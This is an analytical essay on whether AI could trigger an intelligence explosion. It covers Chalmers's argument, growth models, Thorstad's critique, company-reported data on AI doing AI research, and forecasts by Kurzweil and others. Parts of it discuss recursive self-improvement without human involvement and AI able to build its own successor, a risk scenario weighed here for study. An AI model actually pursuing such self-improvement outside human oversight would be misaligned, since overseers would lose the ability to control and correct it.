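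In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, Chalmers said that neither reproduction nor brain emulation is extendible, and that simulated evolution is the most plausible route. *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* suggests ordinary programming as another candidate, since all known software seems improvable. But the improvements would have to be in intelligence, and programmers could improve a word processor for ever without making it intelligent.

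Developers first trained today's language models to imitate human writing, then extended their abilities by training them on problems with checkable answers. More computing power also helps. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tenfold increase in training computation has been associated with a gain of about 15 points, roughly what the best systems now gain in a year. Premise 2 therefore looks fairly safe for mathematics and programming, but less so for work whose success can't be tested quickly.

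For premise 3, Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He points out that Turing differed much less from an average person in intelligence than in what he designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. But Turing also benefited from working when the mathematics and electronics were ready, and most people as clever as he was have designed nothing comparable. Also, one large step doesn't show that later steps will be as large.

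### When gains grow and when they fade

Suppose that people score 100 on some scale and build a machine that scores 110. Every later generation's gain is a fixed multiple m of the gain before it, so after n generations the score is

100 + 10 × (1 + m + m² + … + mⁿ⁻¹).

| Generation | m = 0.8 | m = 1 | m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 134 | 150 | 174 |
| 10 | 145 | 200 | 360 |
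| 20 | 149 | 300 | 1,967 |
| 40 | 150 | 500 | about 73,500 |

If m is 0.8, the gains add up to 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50, and no machine ever scores more than 150. Machines would still have surpassed their makers, so premise 2 would be true and premise 3 might be false. If m is 1.2, the gains grow without limit. The three cases are hard to tell apart early on. After five generations the scores range from 134 to 174, and an imprecise test would show only that progress was rapid.

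Development might also get faster. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into five years. If m is 1 or more, the score becomes infinite after five years, which means the model no longer applies. If m is 0.8, the score still can't pass 150, but faster development brings it to that ceiling sooner.

In reality m would change along the way. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

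R = χa ÷ σ.

Here a is how much a gain in ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of this benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements reinforce one another if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In Burtsev's simple model, ability x runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, and σ = 2 ÷ (1 − x). If χa stays at 5, R starts at 2.5, falls to 1 when x is 0.6, and is 0.5 when x is 0.8. Burtsev places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, purely for illustration. With these numbers, improvements would still reinforce one another as AI passed human level, but would stop doing so before it reached superintelligence. Progress could continue after that, but more slowly, unless researchers found a new method with a higher limit.

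In this model, more computing power or more staff can speed up progress without changing R, because research also gets harder sooner. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence of an explosion. Companies can also jointly pass a threshold that none of them passes alone. If each of two companies has an R of 0.6 from its own improvements and gets another 0.5 from the other's, the pair has an R of 1.1.

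### Thorstad's doubts and some replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these growth rates have had too little scrutiny, and that philosophers who expect self-improving machines to become vastly more intelligent than people rely on "undersupported growth assumptions". Thorstad's 2022 working paper had called the assumptions "implausible". The later claim is more modest but harder to answer, because an opponent has to supply evidence for the growth, not just show that it is possible.

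One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find, as they did in the chip industry. But research can get harder and still accelerate if its products do the research. Chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. If every doubling of density had also doubled the effective number of researchers, one doubling of effort would have led to five more. This didn't happen, because better chips didn't replace the people who designed them. So whether AI can replace AI researchers matters more than whether their problems are getting harder.

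Thorstad also argues that ability grows more slowly than the resources behind it, so exponential growth in computing power may produce only steady gains in intelligence. But whether gains look steady depends on the scale. A chess program that gains 100 Elo points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Nobody has a scale of general intelligence that would settle the matter. It would be more useful to ask whether the time between research advances is getting shorter.

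His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. An AI researcher needs computers to run experiments, not just ideas, and about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. A million AI researchers could all be waiting for the same chips. They might design experiments that need less computing power, but nobody knows how far that would help. In a note for METR (2026), the economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill consider several such bottlenecks, including data and computing power. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

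So Thorstad is right that the case for an explosion is incomplete, but his reasons don't show that m is below 1. AI now does part of the research, so people can try to measure m.

### AI in AI research

People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, partly because they define it differently, as METR's note explains. Some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI development, which is well under way. Others reserve it for AI that improves itself with no human help, which even Anthropic says hasn't happened.

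Anthropic rates AI's role in its own research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4 ("leads"), Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In over 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. None of the work was rated AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records.

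| Evidence | Reported change | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions where Claude did better than people | 50% for models of 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Speed-up from using Claude | About 4 times | Anthropic's staff, in a company survey |
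| Share of research computing that runs internal coding agents | 100 times as large after six months | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain from using AI | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers, in a METR survey |

All of these figures are self-reported, either by companies or by workers estimating their own productivity. Companies that sell AI have an interest in showing that it is useful. Even the METR survey records only what workers believe, and in an earlier METR experiment, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

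The figures also measure different things. OpenAI's figure measures how much computing its agents use, not what they achieve. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from an OpenAI report that also measures use. It shows the median researcher's AI spending rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Lines of code are a closer measure of output, but eight times as many lines can represent much less than eight times as much progress.

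Suppose the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the researchers' time and now takes none. If everything else takes as long as before, research goes 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the other work, but a small amount of slow work can limit the speed of the whole project. If AI does 90 per cent of a project ten times as fast and people do the remaining 10 per cent at their old speed, the project goes only 5.3 times as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

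Outsiders have begun to check such claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) judges that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report doesn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR found that the staff survey cited in the report provides little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's difficulty in estimating such effects. METR also says Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

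### A first estimate of the multiplier

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. (Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a developer needs to reach a given ability.) Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
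- The effect of ability on research is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up over a period in which Claude gained 16 points, which gives ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 0.087.
- The effect of efficiency on ability is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e. It is about 6.5.

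The product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56. For it to reach 1, each point would have to add about 15 per cent to research effort, but each point seems to have added only about 9 per cent. Over all 16 points, the speed-up would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study, but their paper also cites a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year.

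| Growth of efficiency | Speed-up from AI | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 2 times | 0.28 |
| 3 times a year | 4 times | 0.56 |
| 10 times a year | 2 times | 0.59 |
| 10 times a year | 4 times | 1.18 |

The loop sustains itself in the last row, but that row relies on the fourfold speed-up, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. It also treats a speed-up in engineers' work as a speed-up in all research, much of which consists of running experiments. On balance, their conclusion that the feedback is still too weak to sustain the loop seems right, but it describes an average since early 2025. They think the effect of each point has been growing, so the latest value could be well above that average.

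The calculation leaves out money. Better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which help make better AI. That makes an acceleration more likely, although local opposition can slow it. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not bring AI that exceeds people overall. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Improvements to a program are easy to check, so AI could keep getting better at optimization while making slow progress on messier work. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. A narrow acceleration might spread, for example if a system very good at optimization discovered how to learn new tasks from very little experience.

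### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a machine would pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. One did so in 2025, by a lenient standard. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass a much harder version, in which each of three judges interviews every contestant for two hours. The 1990 forecast was good, but passing the short test turned out to require much less than general human-level ability.

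Ray Kurzweil's hardware forecast was less accurate. In 1999 he predicted that by about 2020 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he estimated at 20 million billion calculations per second. A graphics card that sold for $700 in 2020 performed about 30 trillion per second at standard precision. At that price, his forecast for $1,000 was nearly 500 times too high, a gap that would take about 22 years to close at the measured pace of improvement.

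Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level in 2029. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, writes that Kurzweil based this date on machines reaching a trillion operations per second. That can't be the whole basis, since a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had already passed that speed in 1996. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but partly for the wrong reason, because heavy spending will have made up for the slow fall in chip prices.

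Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* notes that Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps both 2029 and 2045, his date for the Singularity. His predictions of what will happen in 2045 have varied more. In 2005 he wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. More recently he told The Guardian that people would expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, through tiny robots in the brain. In the 2024 book, he writes that computing per dollar doubles about every 16 months, which would multiply it by about 55,000 between 2024 and 2045. The rest of the millionfold increase would have to come from more spending or better methods.

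The economist John Quiggin, who reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book when it came out, jokes in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. That is a fair criticism of the field's history, including I. J. Good's predictions, but not of Kurzweil, who has kept his dates. His forecast put the Singularity forty years away in 2005 and puts it nineteen years away now.

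### Other forecasts

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| Kurzweil, since 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
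| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, counts a system as weakly general if it passes a few written tests and plays an old video game. Its requirements for a general AI system include passing a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a record of accurate predictions, requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a machine that failed only as a therapist wouldn't qualify.

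The institute's dates are also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists. The median panellist sees an 80 per cent chance of that, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If the other 20 per cent counted as "later or never", the median date would move beyond 2050. But the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

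The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts much more weight on trends. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague estimate that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4½ months. The horizon would need about seven doublings to grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours. If each took 4 months, AI would complete half of such year-long tasks by the middle of 2028. At the average pace since 2019, about six and a half months per doubling, it would do so by the end of 2029. The date depends much less on the doubling time than on whether METR's tasks resemble the rest of human work, which can't be inferred from the trend.

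Not everyone who expects capable AI soon expects an intelligence explosion. In August 2025, METR published a small study in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters.

### What the forecasts owe to evolution

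Neither Good's argument nor the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues mentions evolution's speed or intelligence. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from the performance of machines. Forecasters on Metaculus or the institute's panel may have evolution in mind, but nobody asks them to compare it with people. Chalmers does use evolution to support premise 1, along with a second argument that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. His premises 2 and 3 concern what happens after human-level AI exists, which is a point natural selection has never started from.

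In his 2024 book, Kurzweil still compares the growth of brains with the growth of computing. He says that evolution added about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, while computing per dollar doubles about every 16 months. Neither brain volume nor computing per dollar measures intelligence. He bases his predicted dates for machines surpassing human intelligence only on the computing trend, so they would be the same if brains had grown ten times as fast.
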